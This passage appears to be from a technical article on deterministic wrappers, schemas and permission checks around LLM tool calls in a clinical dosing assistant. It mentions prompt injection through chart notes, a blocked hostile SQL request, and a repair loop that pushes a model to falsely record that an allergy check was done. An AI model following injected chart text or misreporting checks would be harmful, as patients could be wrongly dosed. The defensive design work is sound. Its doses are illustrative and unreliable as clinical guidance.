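For the dose question, α is 0.80 and the mask changes little. For the reversal question, the model put 95% of its probability on something other than a tool, probably the start of an explanation. The mask removes that 95%, and dividing by 0.05 turns a 3% option into a 60% one. The remaining probabilities must add up to 1, so the software will always draw one of the three tools, however little the model favoured any of them. At temperature zero, it would look up a dose every time.

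Adding "none of these" to the list lets the model assign this probability to an allowed answer. If the model gave that entry 0.15, α would rise to 0.20 and "none of these" would get 75% after rescaling. But the mask can't make the model prefer that entry, and the models in the coding test by de Almeida and colleagues rarely chose an empty answer.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call α the feasible mass. They measure the distortion at each step as log(1/α), which is 0.22 for the dose question and 3.0 for the reversal question. The distortion adds up over the output. A developer with access to the model's probabilities could send requests with a low α to the pharmacist. But α is a crude signal, because it is also low when the model would choose the right tool but start its reply with "Sure" instead of a bracket.

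Masking can also distort the model's probabilities when a name takes several tokens, as most do. The mask checks only whether the text so far can still become a valid entry, not how likely the model is to finish it that way. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The rules allow 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. A model with no preference should produce each allowed string with probability 1/17. Under the mask, it starts with 0 half the time and can then add only zeros, so it produces 00000 with probability 1/2.

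The same thing could happen with drug names. Suppose a doctor asks about enalapril, a blood pressure drug that isn't on the list, and the model's tokenizer splits both "enalapril" and "enoxaparin" after "en". The mask allows "en" because enoxaparin is on the list, then blocks "alapril" and leaves "oxaparin" as the only continuation. The output is a valid call for enoxaparin, an anticoagulant, even though the model never gave that drug the highest probability.

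Özgü and colleagues correct for this with a small trained program that estimates how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. By a standard statistical measure, it brought the output four to five times closer to the model's own probabilities than masking did, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. For a short list, code can solve the problem exactly if the model's software exposes the probabilities. With 400 drugs, it can compute the model's probability for each complete name and rescale the results to sum to one. The probability of "enoxaparin" would then be close to zero for a question about enalapril.

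### Whether forcing a format makes answers worse

Masking guarantees the form of an output, but researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how it affects the content. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), from a team at the company Appier, compared free text with answers in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and concluded that strict formats can hinder reasoning. When Llama 3 8B had to join the last letters of four names, it scored about 70% in free text and under 10% in JSON. But classification sometimes improved. Gemini 1.5 Flash did significantly better in JSON on DDXPlus, a set of diagnosis questions.

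Kurt pointed out in *Say What You Mean* that the study's free-text and JSON prompts were different. He works for .txt, which develops structured generation software, so he had an interest in the outcome, but his objection is sound. One JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. With matching prompts, the same model scored 73% on the puzzle without the mask and 77% with it. With the mask, its scores also rose from 77% to 78% on grade-school mathematics and from 41% to 44% on a task about tracking shuffled objects. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a blog post from neither side, accepted that the original study had major flaws but still concluded that structured output can reduce performance.

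Later studies separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of the mask. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. On the reasoning tasks, the six models with downloadable weights averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and to 55.7% when the mask was added, so most of the loss came from the request. Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or no accuracy in JSON. But when a mask forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, an older format, it lost 59 points on mathematics because it filled the answer field with placeholders.

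In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that the mask can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the preceding reasoning and the expected format stay the same. The proof is short. Under the mask, the probability of a complete answer is its original probability divided by the α of every step:

q(correct answer) = p(correct answer) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

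No α exceeds 1, so the division can't make the number smaller. Tests on eleven open models supported this, showing gains of up to 17.4% when the mask also ruled out impossible answers, such as a word of the wrong length.

This is compatible with the distortion that Özgü and colleagues describe. In their example, each string that starts with 1 keeps its original probability of 1/32, while 00000 rises from 1/32 to 1/2. The mask does not lower the probability of the right answer, but it can shift a lot of probability to one wrong answer from outputs that the software would otherwise have rejected. The proof also assumes that the correct answer is on the list. If a doctor asks about a drug that is not listed and there is no "none of these" option, the model cannot answer correctly under the mask.

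One result is hard to reconcile with the proof. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn 200 requests into calls to a calendar tool. Every call fitted the schema with or without a mask, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Because the unmasked calls were already valid, a mask that enforced the same schema should have changed almost nothing. Ray's decoder may have been stricter than the schema, for instance about spacing or field order, or the two setups may have differed in some other way. Ray also found that another model's accuracy depended on which decoding software ran it. Developers should therefore compare masked and unmasked calls on the software the hospital will use.

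Clinical evidence is limited. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) measured how well models find and label medical terms in Japanese text. For seven models, enforcing a schema changed the F1 score by between −0.014 and +0.008. Two models that normally reason before they answer did much worse when the schema covered the whole response, because this prevented them from reasoning first. One of them found no correct terms.

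A worked example from Reddy and colleagues shows how this can happen. They asked a model for x when 3(2x − 1) = 81, and allowed only a JSON object with the answer. It wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When the model wrote a free draft before filling in the object, it correctly answered 14. This method raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 15.2% to 39.0%. Lee and colleagues also tried using a second call to reformat a free answer, which significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids the second call by letting the model reason freely until it generates a trigger token, when the software switches on the mask. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens.

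Most of these losses come from small models and multi-step puzzles. Picking one of 400 drugs is closer to classification, where a restricted format can help, so a current model would probably lose little in the dosing assistant. Still, letting the model reason before the mask starts has almost no downside. The wrapper discards the reasoning before step 2, so none of it can reach a tool or the doctor's screen.

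### Schema, permitted set and values

For the doctor's question, the model generates this call:

```
{
  "tool": "dose_lookup",
  "arguments": { "drug": "enoxaparin_prevention" }
}
```

Step 2 compares it with the tool's schema:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["tool", "arguments"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "tool": { "const": "dose_lookup" },
    "arguments": {
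      "type": "object",
      "required": ["drug"],
      "additionalProperties": false,
      "properties": {
        "drug": { "enum": ["enoxaparin_prevention",
                           "enoxaparin_treatment", ...] }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `enum` line contains the value list, shortened here. The two `additionalProperties` lines reject any field that the schema doesn't name. The doctor's call passes, but it would fail if the model added a dose or a patient number, even though the tool could have ignored the extra field.

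This check is still useful after constrained decoding because masks don't always produce complete output. A model can, for example, reach its length limit before it closes the last bracket. In the format tests by Lee and colleagues, the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) reached 100% with five small models on 14 tasks, up from between 78.6% and 92.9%, but content errors remained, especially in function calls with several steps.

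In step 3, the wrapper checks whether the call is in the permitted set, which can change as the work proceeds. When the doctor opens the assistant, code fetches the creatinine and weight and computes the clearance. If that succeeds, the set contains a `dose_lookup` call for each drug on the list, `fetch_creatinine`, `refer_to_pharmacist` and "none of these". If the patient is on dialysis or the creatinine is too old, the set contains no `dose_lookup` calls. This patient's creatinine is recent and stable, so the call is in the set.

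Xu and colleagues propose predefined pathways that work this way. Each pathway is a finite-state machine, a fixed map of states and the moves allowed between them. The map also specifies how long a result stays valid and whether a later result may replace it. A tester can check these rules before any patient is involved.

Code can build the schema from the current permitted set, so that the mask and the lookup use the same list. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026), a study of agents that share memory, does this for every decision. Its schema lists each identifier and action the model may use at that moment, along with the revision of the requirement that the decision is based on. The wrapper should still repeat the lookup after the model answers. A nurse might record the start of dialysis in the few seconds the model takes, and a call that was permitted when generation began would no longer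 be permitted.

Step 4 checks values. Two arguments can each be on their own list but make no sense together. If the drug and the indication were separate arguments, "amoxicillin" and "prevent clots" would both be valid, but the dose table has no row for the pair. Combined entries such as `enoxaparin_prevention` avoid this. The assistant's call has only one argument, so this step mostly checks the values that code took from the chart.

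Each of those values needs its unit attached, because a range check often misses a wrong unit. The patient weighs 60 kg, or 132 pounds. If the chart stored 132 and the code treated it as kilograms, a check for weights between 30 and 250 kg would accept it. Her calculated clearance would be about 60 mL/min instead of 27, two dose bands too high. Xu and colleagues keep each measurement's unit, origin and validation status attached as it passes between tools. The wrapper can then convert values with known units and reject those without units. It can also compare the new weight with the previous one and prompt the doctor to check a sudden doubling. Here the creatinine is recorded as 1.6 mg/dL and the weight as 60 kg, and both pass.

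### Whose patient, and who is asking

The model never supplies a patient identifier, so the call doesn't contain one. In step 5, the wrapper takes the identifier from the session and checks that this doctor may see this chart and use this tool. Many hospital systems support SMART on FHIR, a standard that gives an app an access token at login, along with the identifier of the patient whose chart is open. The wrapper holds both and puts neither in the prompt. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* uses a similar separation, keeping the identifiers of a record's owner in the surrounding code and out of the messages between models.

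If the model supplied the patient identifier as an argument, the list of allowed values would have to contain every patient in the hospital, and a single wrong digit could produce a valid call about someone else. A chart note written to mislead the model might also cause it to change the identifier. The model can't switch patients, by mistake or because someone manipulated it, when the identity is bound to the session. If the doctor types "and what about the man in bed 4?", the assistant has to ask the doctor to open that patient's chart.

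If the patient's identity is bound to the session, a doctor who sends a question and then opens another chart may see the answer beside the wrong name. The wrapper should tie each question to the patient whose chart is open when the doctor sends it, and check that the same chart is still open before displaying the answer.

### Running the tool and writing the reply

In step 6, the wrapper finds `dose_lookup` in a fixed table of functions and runs it with the approved drug, the patient from the session and the clearance band from the code. It never executes text that the model wrote. *CyberNeuro* (2026), a system for analysing brain scans and clinical data, calls this arrangement "LLM-routed but tool-deterministic". Its model proposes a plan, and code checks each tool's identity, parameters, input types and output destination. A separate component runs only the validated calls, and a new tool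 can't run until somebody registers it.

The tool may still fail, for instance because the database doesn't respond. The wrapper can then repeat the same call, but it shouldn't ask the model for a different one, because the choice of tool didn't cause the failure. For this patient, the tool returns 30 mg once a day, from the row for a clearance under 30.

Step 7 puts the result into a template: "Enoxaparin to prevent clots: 30 mg once a day. Creatinine clearance 27 mL/min, from a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL at 06:10 today." The drug's name and purpose come from the list entry, so the doctor can see which entry the model picked.

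If the model writes the reply instead, code has to compare the text with the tool's output. Checking only that every number in the text appears in the output is too weak. "Give 27 mg; her clearance is 30" would pass, because both numbers are in the output. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check for documents such as insurance claims. The code searches the source for each value, exactly or approximately, and scores a match higher if it appears near the expected label. It also tests whether related values agree, such as whether invoice items add up to the total. The paper was produced by the company FlowX.AI, and its case study uses illustrative figures, so it doesn't show how well the method works. Even a perfect match of numbers and labels wouldn't catch added advice that contains no number, such as the earlier suggestion to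 stop aspirin.

### Reject, retry, refer

When a call fails, the wrapper can return the error to the model and ask for another attempt. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (July 2026), Shen measured how often this works. Each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, turned 320 written clinical scenarios into structured records with diagnosis codes, procedure codes, drug frequencies and units. The prompt described the schema and gave two examples. A deterministic program then checked every required field for presence, type, allowed values, format and range. If it found errors, the model received a list of them and tried again, up to three times.

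| Model | Valid at first | After one repair | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 95.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma2 9B | 89.4% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| All 960 records | 89.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Of the 106 invalid records, the first repair fixed 77, the second 19 and the third none. Nearly all the errors were in notation. The models wrote BD for "twice a day" where the schema required BID, or CPT_74140 where it required 74140. Code could correct both with a table of synonyms, without calling the model again.

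One of the ten records that stayed invalid had the unit mg/kg/hour, but the schema allowed only mg, ml, g, mcg and "units". Infusions are normally dosed at a rate per kilogram per hour, so the list was incomplete and retrying should not have fixed the error. Constrained decoding would have forced the model to pick one of the five listed units, and the record would have passed with a wrong unit. Without constrained decoding, the failure was visible and a person could have extended the list.

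The study measured only the form of the output. Its checker didn't test whether a code exists or suits the patient. The schema is also dangerous, because the two fields that record whether someone has checked for allergies and drug interactions accept only "true". If a model correctly enters "false", the checker flags an error and the repair prompt asks for a correction. The easiest correction is to write "true", even though nobody has checked. In a wrapper, the code that runs the allergy check should set such a field, and the model should have no access to it.

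Retries can do harm in the dosing assistant too. If the wrapper rejected "enalapril" and returned the list of allowed drugs, the model might try "enoxaparin" next, and that call would pass. The pseudocode therefore retries only when the call doesn't fit the schema, and the feedback should name the faulty field without suggesting a value. If a call fails a later check, the wrapper sends it to the pharmacist at once, unless the failed check is authorisation, in which case the wrapper refuses the call. Retries can't help when a call is valid but wrong, as Ray notes, because no check has failed.

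Systems differ in how many attempts they allow. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* permits one correction and treats a second violation as a failure. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes a system that also permits one correction. Fixed code checks the database query, arithmetic, units and ranges, and a second model from a different provider then accepts the draft, returns it for repair or abstains. To make a repair, the first model has to write and run a new query rather than just replace a number, and the result goes through every check again. If the second attempt fails or the reviewing model is unavailable, the system gives no answer. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents on health records, is more lenient and stops an agent after the same tool has returned the same error five times in a row.

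For the dosing assistant, one retry is a reasonable limit, since the first repair fixed most of the errors in Shen's study and the doctor is waiting. If the retry fails, the pharmacist should receive the original message and the reason for the failure. Shen proposes human review for unresolved cases but didn't test it. A hospital would have to check whether a pharmacist is available overnight and decide what the doctor should do in the meantime.

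### FastOMOP: rules around a model that writes queries

Many developers connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and calling tools. Microsoft points out that MCP has no built-in point where code checks a call against policy before the call runs, so developers have to add the checks themselves. Microsoft made this point when presenting its own toolkit for adding them.

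Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues (2026), in *FastOMOP*, put them inside the MCP server, the program that gives the model access to a database. Their system answers questions such as "How many patients are taking dalteparin?" from hospital records in OMOP, a standard database layout for research. It is less restricted than the dosing assistant because the model writes its own database query in the language SQL. Nobody can list every acceptable query in advance, so the governance layer applies rules to whatever the model writes:

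- **Listed operations.** A query may use only operations that the configuration explicitly permits, and may read only approved tables.
- **Blocked operations.** Some operations, such as deleting a table, fail in every context.
- **Site policy.** Each hospital sets its own limits in a configuration file, for example on columns that identify patients.

The dosing assistant does not need a list of blocked operations, since anything outside its permitted set already fails. With an open-ended language like SQL, a list of blocked operations protects against a mistake in the permitted list. The rules run in a separate process from the model, so nothing the model writes can switch them off.

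The team wrote 20 hostile requests, such as "Truncate the visit_occurrence table", and the server blocked all 20. Most are blunt, and none disguises its purpose over several steps. Even if they were a random sample of attacks, blocking all 20 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. The team calls for larger tests.

The system also turned away all 20 questions that had nothing to do with the database, including one about the capital of Australia. These refusals probably depended mostly on the model, because the rules examine queries, and a question about Australia reaches them only if the model turns it into a query. The paper nevertheless presents both results as evidence that its architecture is safe whichever model it uses.

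The team then tested accuracy on 2,047 questions with known answers. The system answered 94% correctly on synthetic data, 86.5% on records from an English hospital trust and 84% on MIMIC-IV, a public set of American hospital records. For questions that combined three or more clinical concepts, accuracy fell to 40%. The governance layer can let wrong answers through, because a query that counts the wrong patients can still be read-only, use approved tables and comply with site policy.

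## What the wrapper guarantees and what it does not

As with FastOMOP, the code in all wrappers can check whether a call is on a list but usually can't check whether it suits the patient.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let P(s) be the permitted set when the session is in state s. The guarantee is:

Whatever text the model generates, if the wrapper runs a call c in state s, then c ∈ P(s).

Every tool call that runs is in the permitted set, because a tool can start only at the line `run(call, session.patient)`. The program reaches that line only after it has found the call in the set, and no line in between changes the call.

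This argument assumes nothing about the model, so it holds for a good model, a bad one or random text, and it still holds after the provider replaces the model. It is a proof, so it doesn't depend on a sample of answers. AnemiaCare HD's 300 correct answers, by contrast, were still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%.

The proof ignores how the model chooses, so it can't show that the choice is good. It also can't show that the software is useful, because a wrapper that refused every call would satisfy the same guarantee. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, therefore checks separately whether a policy excludes forbidden actions and whether legitimate work can still finish.

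The guarantee is only as good as its assumptions:

- **The checking code has no bugs.** Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of their checker in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs about a program. They still have to trust the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to that core.
- **The model has no other way to act.** *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) calls this complete mediation. The assumption fails if the model can also use a web browser that the wrapper doesn't control.
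- **Each tool does only what its entry describes.** If `dose_lookup` also wrote the dose into the chart, a permitted call would have an effect that nobody approved.
- **The lists match what people meant to approve.** The wrapper can't enforce a rule that someone forgot to write down.
- **No free-text argument acts as a command.** Suppose `refer_to_pharmacist` had a `note` field for the model to fill in. Any note would pass, including "give 60 mg now", and a busy pharmacist might follow it.
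- **Nothing changes between the check and the run.** The proofs for Agenra assume one call at a time. With parallel calls, one call could change the chart after another had passed its check.

Even when all of these hold, a permitted call can still harm the patient.

### An old creatinine that passes every check

In the dosing assistant, code fetches the creatinine result. Suppose the developer had instead let the model choose the result and had dropped the 48-hour age limit, so that doctors could also ask about the past. `compute_clearance` would then take the identifier of a creatinine result as its argument, and the value list would contain every creatinine result in the patient's chart.

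The 78-year-old woman has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL from this morning. Her chart also has a result of 0.9, labelled "baseline", from a clinic visit last year. When the doctor asks for a dose, the model selects the 0.9.

The call fits the schema. The result is on the list because it belongs to this patient. Its unit is correct, and 0.9 is well inside any plausible range. The doctor is entitled to see it. The wrapper therefore runs the calculation:

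(140 − 78) × 60 × 0.85 / (72 × 0.9) ≈ 49 mL/min

| Creatinine selected | Clearance | Row of the dose table | To prevent clots | To treat a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 mg/dL, today | 27 mL/min | Under 30 | 30 mg once a day | 60 mg once a day |
| 0.9 mg/dL, last year | 49 mL/min | 30 to 49 | 40 mg once a day | 60 mg twice a day |

The error gives her a third more anticoagulant than she should get for prevention, or twice the correct daily dose for treatment. Her kidneys clear the drug slowly, so the doubled dose could cause serious bleeding. The reply template prints the creatinine with its date, so a careful doctor may notice the error, but none of the wrapper's checks would detect it.

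Restoring the 48-hour limit would help by rejecting last year's value. But a result of 1.4 from yesterday would pass the limit and give a clearance of 31, which is also in the wrong row.

The better fix is to remove the creatinine argument. If `compute_clearance` fetches the latest result itself, the model can't select an older one. The tool should define "latest" by when the sample was taken, not when the result was reported, because the result of a 06:10 sample may come back from the laboratory after the result of a 09:00 sample.

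### Taking choices away from the model

The same repair works for any argument whose correct value the code can compute from a rule and data it can read. The model still has to fill in the drug and the indication, because they depend on what the doctor means.

In *SafeRun* (2026), a system that writes training plans for runners, the model does the "soft interpretation" of what the runner wants, and a fixed solver does the "hard enforcement" of limits on training load. If the model misinterprets the runner's goal, the solver can still return a plan that stays within every limit but serves the wrong purpose.

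Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, found some evidence that removing a choice works better than asking a model to choose well. Wahi's team had a model grade the quality of 54 code repositories and tried to make its grades match a set of reference scores. Over four successive rewrites of the grading instructions, exact agreement fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. The team then changed only the output format, requiring the model to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. That gain is five repositories, measured in single runs, and a model had produced most of the reference scores. These results support the idea only as a design heuristic, which is how Wahi presents it.

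Removing a choice from the model also removes something the software could do. With the repaired tool, the assistant can't answer "What was her clearance before this illness?" The developer could add a separate tool, `clearance_history`, that displays past values and can't pass them to `dose_lookup`. The assistant could then answer the question without reintroducing the dosing error, but the model would have one more tool to confuse with the others. If the rule inside a tool is wrong, it will be wrong for every patient, whereas a model's mistakes tend to be scattered. However, a pharmacist can find the faulty rule by reading it.

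Shivakumar and colleagues restrict where an argument's value can come from without removing the argument. In their example, an agent may email the public part of a private report to a colleague. An origin rule requires the body of the email to be the output of a particular cleaning tool, and the checker tests the record of how the value was produced as well as its content. In the dosing assistant, a similar rule could require every clearance to come from `compute_clearance`. But the rule covers only the last step, so an email body would also pass if the cleaning tool had produced it from an unrelated document. Likewise, a clearance computed from last year's creatinine would pass. Shivakumar and colleagues closed the gap in their example with a second rule on the cleaning tool's input, but somebody had to think of that rule too.

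### Other ways a permitted call can be wrong

The model can pick the wrong tool. In one test by Lee and colleagues, an agent had to count how often staff had recorded a patient's ostomy output (waste from a surgical opening in the abdomen) since a given date. It searched the procedure records, found no match among the 98 it received, and answered 0. Staff had stored the measurements as observations, and the correct count was 68. Searching procedures and searching observations are both read-only, so a wrapper that offered both searches would have allowed the wrong one. The answer of 0 was also plausible, since a patient may well have no such measurements.

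Valid calls can still run in the wrong order. If the model computes the clearance before fetching a new creatinine result, the dose depends on the old one. The wrapper can prevent this by permitting `compute_clearance` only after a creatinine fetch in the same request. The guarantee then also covers the order of these calls.

Permissions that depend on earlier calls are easy to get wrong. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The checker searches its permissions from the top and finds a single-use permission for B, then one for A. If an engineer widens the top permission to cover either object, deleting A uses up that permission. The agent can then delete A again, which should be forbidden, and can no longer delete B. The researchers' tool compares old and new permissions before a change goes live. In a test on 51 changes that they wrote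 themselves, it approved all 21 that kept existing work possible and none of the 30 that didn't.

The model may fail to make a necessary call, and the guarantee would still hold because it only restricts what runs. Suppose the doctor writes, "enox to prevent clots, platelets falling since Tuesday, what dose?" Falling platelets in a patient on this kind of drug can be a sign of a dangerous immune reaction, so the model should call `refer_to_pharmacist`. If it calls only `dose_lookup`, the doctor gets the correct dose of a drug that the patient perhaps should not receive.

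*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that letting a model control the steps leads to omissions. A model that has to read several web pages in turn may read one twice, skip another or stop early. If each step goes right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all 20 steps in a sequence go right only 82% of the time. A better model makes each error rarer, but only a loop written in code guarantees that every step runs. In a wrapper, code can run the required steps or hold back the dose until, say, an allergy check has finished. It can't do either for a step that is needed only because of something in the doctor's sentence, since the model has to recognise that need.

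Calls that are safe individually can be harmful in combination. Enoxaparin and apixaban are both anticoagulants, and each may be at the right dose for a patient's kidneys, but taking both could cause severe bleeding. A pharmacist can review 400 drug entries one by one, but they form 79,800 pairs, so the wrapper needs an interaction database and a record of what the patient already takes.

An action can also be harmful when repeated. If the assistant could place orders, a request might time out after the order had gone through, and an automatic retry would place a second one. Shivakumar and colleagues count each attempt against its limit before the tool runs, even if the tool then fails. This prevents the duplicate, but a person has to step in after a real failure. When they raised the number of permitted emails from one to two, every earlier task still worked, but the agent could now send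 the report twice.

The rule inside a tool can be out of date. Until 2016, the US label for the diabetes drug metformin ruled out women with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL or more. The FDA then replaced that cut-off with one based on estimated filtration rate, which allows the drug for some patients whom the old rule excluded. A tool with the old rule would still rule out metformin for those patients, even though every call to the tool would be on the approved list.

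A rule written in two places can also become inconsistent. In Wahi's system, the prompt allowed a model to add three examples to a text per turn, but the checking code rejected more than one. The same could happen in a hospital if a pharmacist updated the dose table and nobody updated the description of it that the model reads.

Finally, the model may give a wrong explanation for a correct result. For example, the assistant shows 30 mg, and the model adds that the dose is low because of the patient's age, when the real reason is her clearance. A doctor who believes the explanation may leave the dose at 30 mg when her kidneys recover, or give the full dose to a younger patient with the same clearance. A fixed template avoids this by printing the clearance that the tool used.

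### Why identical requests can get different answers

The wrapper always gives the same verdict on the same call. The whole system gives the same answer only if the model also makes the same call every time, and most models don't.

Even at temperature zero, rounding can change the model's scores. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding the sum removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

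*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that the main cause of the variation is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a doctor's request can produce slightly different scores when more or fewer people are using the model. Many engineers had blamed processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time.

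The lab asked one model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The lab then changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 short requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch size as the largest source of variation, and describes how the fix was built into SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

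A tool call has only a few tokens, so it has fewer chances to differ between runs than an essay does. But rounding matters most when two options have nearly equal scores, which is likely when a message is ambiguous. For "enox, clot, bad kidneys", the entries for preventing and treating a clot might score almost the same. A tiny change could then decide whether the screen shows 30 mg or 60 mg, and the wrapper permits both calls.

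In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) measured in October how current commercial models behave on a task with a closed list of answers. Each model read public FDA documents about blood glucose meters and decided whether they met a requirement. It had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", and quote its evidence. Suzuki tested 14 deployments, made up of seven models each accessed through two services. Every deployment received each of 70 prompts five times on each of two days.

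None of the 14 deployments returned identical output for every prompt, and 12 changed at least one of the three-way answers. On a single day, the number of prompts with a changed answer ranged from 0 to 18 out of 70. Developers often can no longer set the temperature to zero, because eight deployments rejected the setting and four others ignore it. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the setting but still changed its answer on 4 prompts through one service and on none through the other. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same answers throughout each day but changed one or two overnight.

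Most of these prompts were long, up to 500,000 characters. With prompts of 7,200 to 8,700 characters, three deployments returned identical output all day, so answers to a short dosing request would probably vary less. But Suzuki notes that five identical answers rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

Suzuki also tested the batching explanation directly, with eight senders simultaneously using one server that ran the open model Gemma 4 31B. With the fix on, all 350 outputs were identical to those from a quiet server, while with it off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the answer on 5. The fix made the run take 18% longer. A complete pipeline that uses the fix, from reading documents to recording the answer, gave identical results on 776 assessments, even after interruptions and on another machine with the same type of graphics processor. On a different type, 34 of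 the 776 answers changed. Suzuki's employer sells the pipeline, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the results yet, but the comparison with the fix on and off is simple enough for others to repeat.

A hospital that runs an open model on its own hardware can therefore get the same call for the same input if it keeps the hardware and settings fixed. That makes faults easier to reproduce, but it doesn't make the calls right. A deterministic model that selects last year's creatinine for a given input will select it every time it gets that input. Rewording can also still change the call, because "enox" and "enoxaparin" are different inputs.

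Models vary more when they take several steps. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, 19 office tasks ten times each. The tools were deterministic, as in a wrapper, and the temperature was 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 and their arguments 0.69. The final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time. The differences in arguments rarely caused failures, because many were only different spellings or search phrases. We can't expect the same when arguments come from a closed list, because a different argument then usually means a different drug or indication.

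The final decision and the steps leading to it can also vary independently. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports a setup that made the same decision in every trial on 84% of cases but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In other cases, the tools stayed the same and the decision changed. A tester who compares only decisions or only tool calls will miss some of the variation.

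### "Zero hallucination, by construction"

A hallucination is a statement that a model makes up and presents as fact. Răduță and colleagues promise zero hallucination in their title, and they mean it as a property of the whole system. The model may still make up statements, but the surrounding software should keep them from reaching the user unnoticed.

A wrapper can prevent some kinds of fabrication by construction. The model can't run a tool that doesn't exist or look up a drug that isn't on the list. With a fixed template, the dose on the screen always comes from the dose table. These guarantees don't stop the software from using an old creatinine result. Such a result is real and from the right patient, but using it today can cause harm because it is out of date.

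The check that Răduță and colleagues propose for extracted values would not catch it either. In their worked example, a value gets 0.30 for appearing in the source, 0.40 for being next to the expected label, 0.15 for the right format and 0.15 for a plausible size. An invoice total with two digits swapped scores only 0.30. Last year's creatinine would score 1.00, the same as this morning's, because it appears in the chart next to the word "creatinine", in the right format and at a plausible size.

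The team also rebuilt the matching part of the method and tested it on 2,700 real model responses in which people had marked unsupported statements. The matching part did fairly well on texts written from structured records, with an F1 of 0.78, but reached only 0.34 on summaries and on answers to questions. When the team withheld the half of the responses with the weakest support, the share containing a hallucination fell from 35% to 24%.

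Răduță and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "containment is not elimination". They expect several layers of checks to lower the error rate, because an error has to get past all of them. Two layers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%, but only if they fail independently. If both compare values with the chart, both will accept last year's creatinine result, and so would a third layer of the same kind. "No invented drug or dose" would be a fair description of a well-built wrapper with templates, whereas "zero hallucination" suggests to a buyer that the answers are right.

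### Failures that no fixed check catches

Wahi listed real failures and looked for a deterministic safeguard against each, to find out how far such checks can go. The failures come from several months of running systems, mostly for reviewing contracts, in which one model rewrites prompts and another grades the results. Wahi found no deterministic safeguard for three of the eleven kinds of failure.

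One of the three is putting problems in the wrong order of importance. A contract contained a forbidden 36-month term with automatic renewal and also a stray semicolon. The reviewing model correctly flagged the term, but the grading model marked this as a failure because the reviewer had not flagged the semicolon. Another is failing to recognise that two explanations are both valid. A reviewer identified the right clause and gave a sound reason, but the grader rejected the answer because a standard phrase was missing.

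Both failures concern meaning, and similar ones can occur in the dosing assistant. Code can't decide in general whether "clot, bad kidneys" means preventing a clot or treating one, or whether falling platelets matter more than the dose the doctor asked for. If fixed rules could settle such questions, the assistant would not need a model. The number three has no special significance for clinical software, because Wahi recorded the failures that occurred in legal and programming work, with models from a single family.

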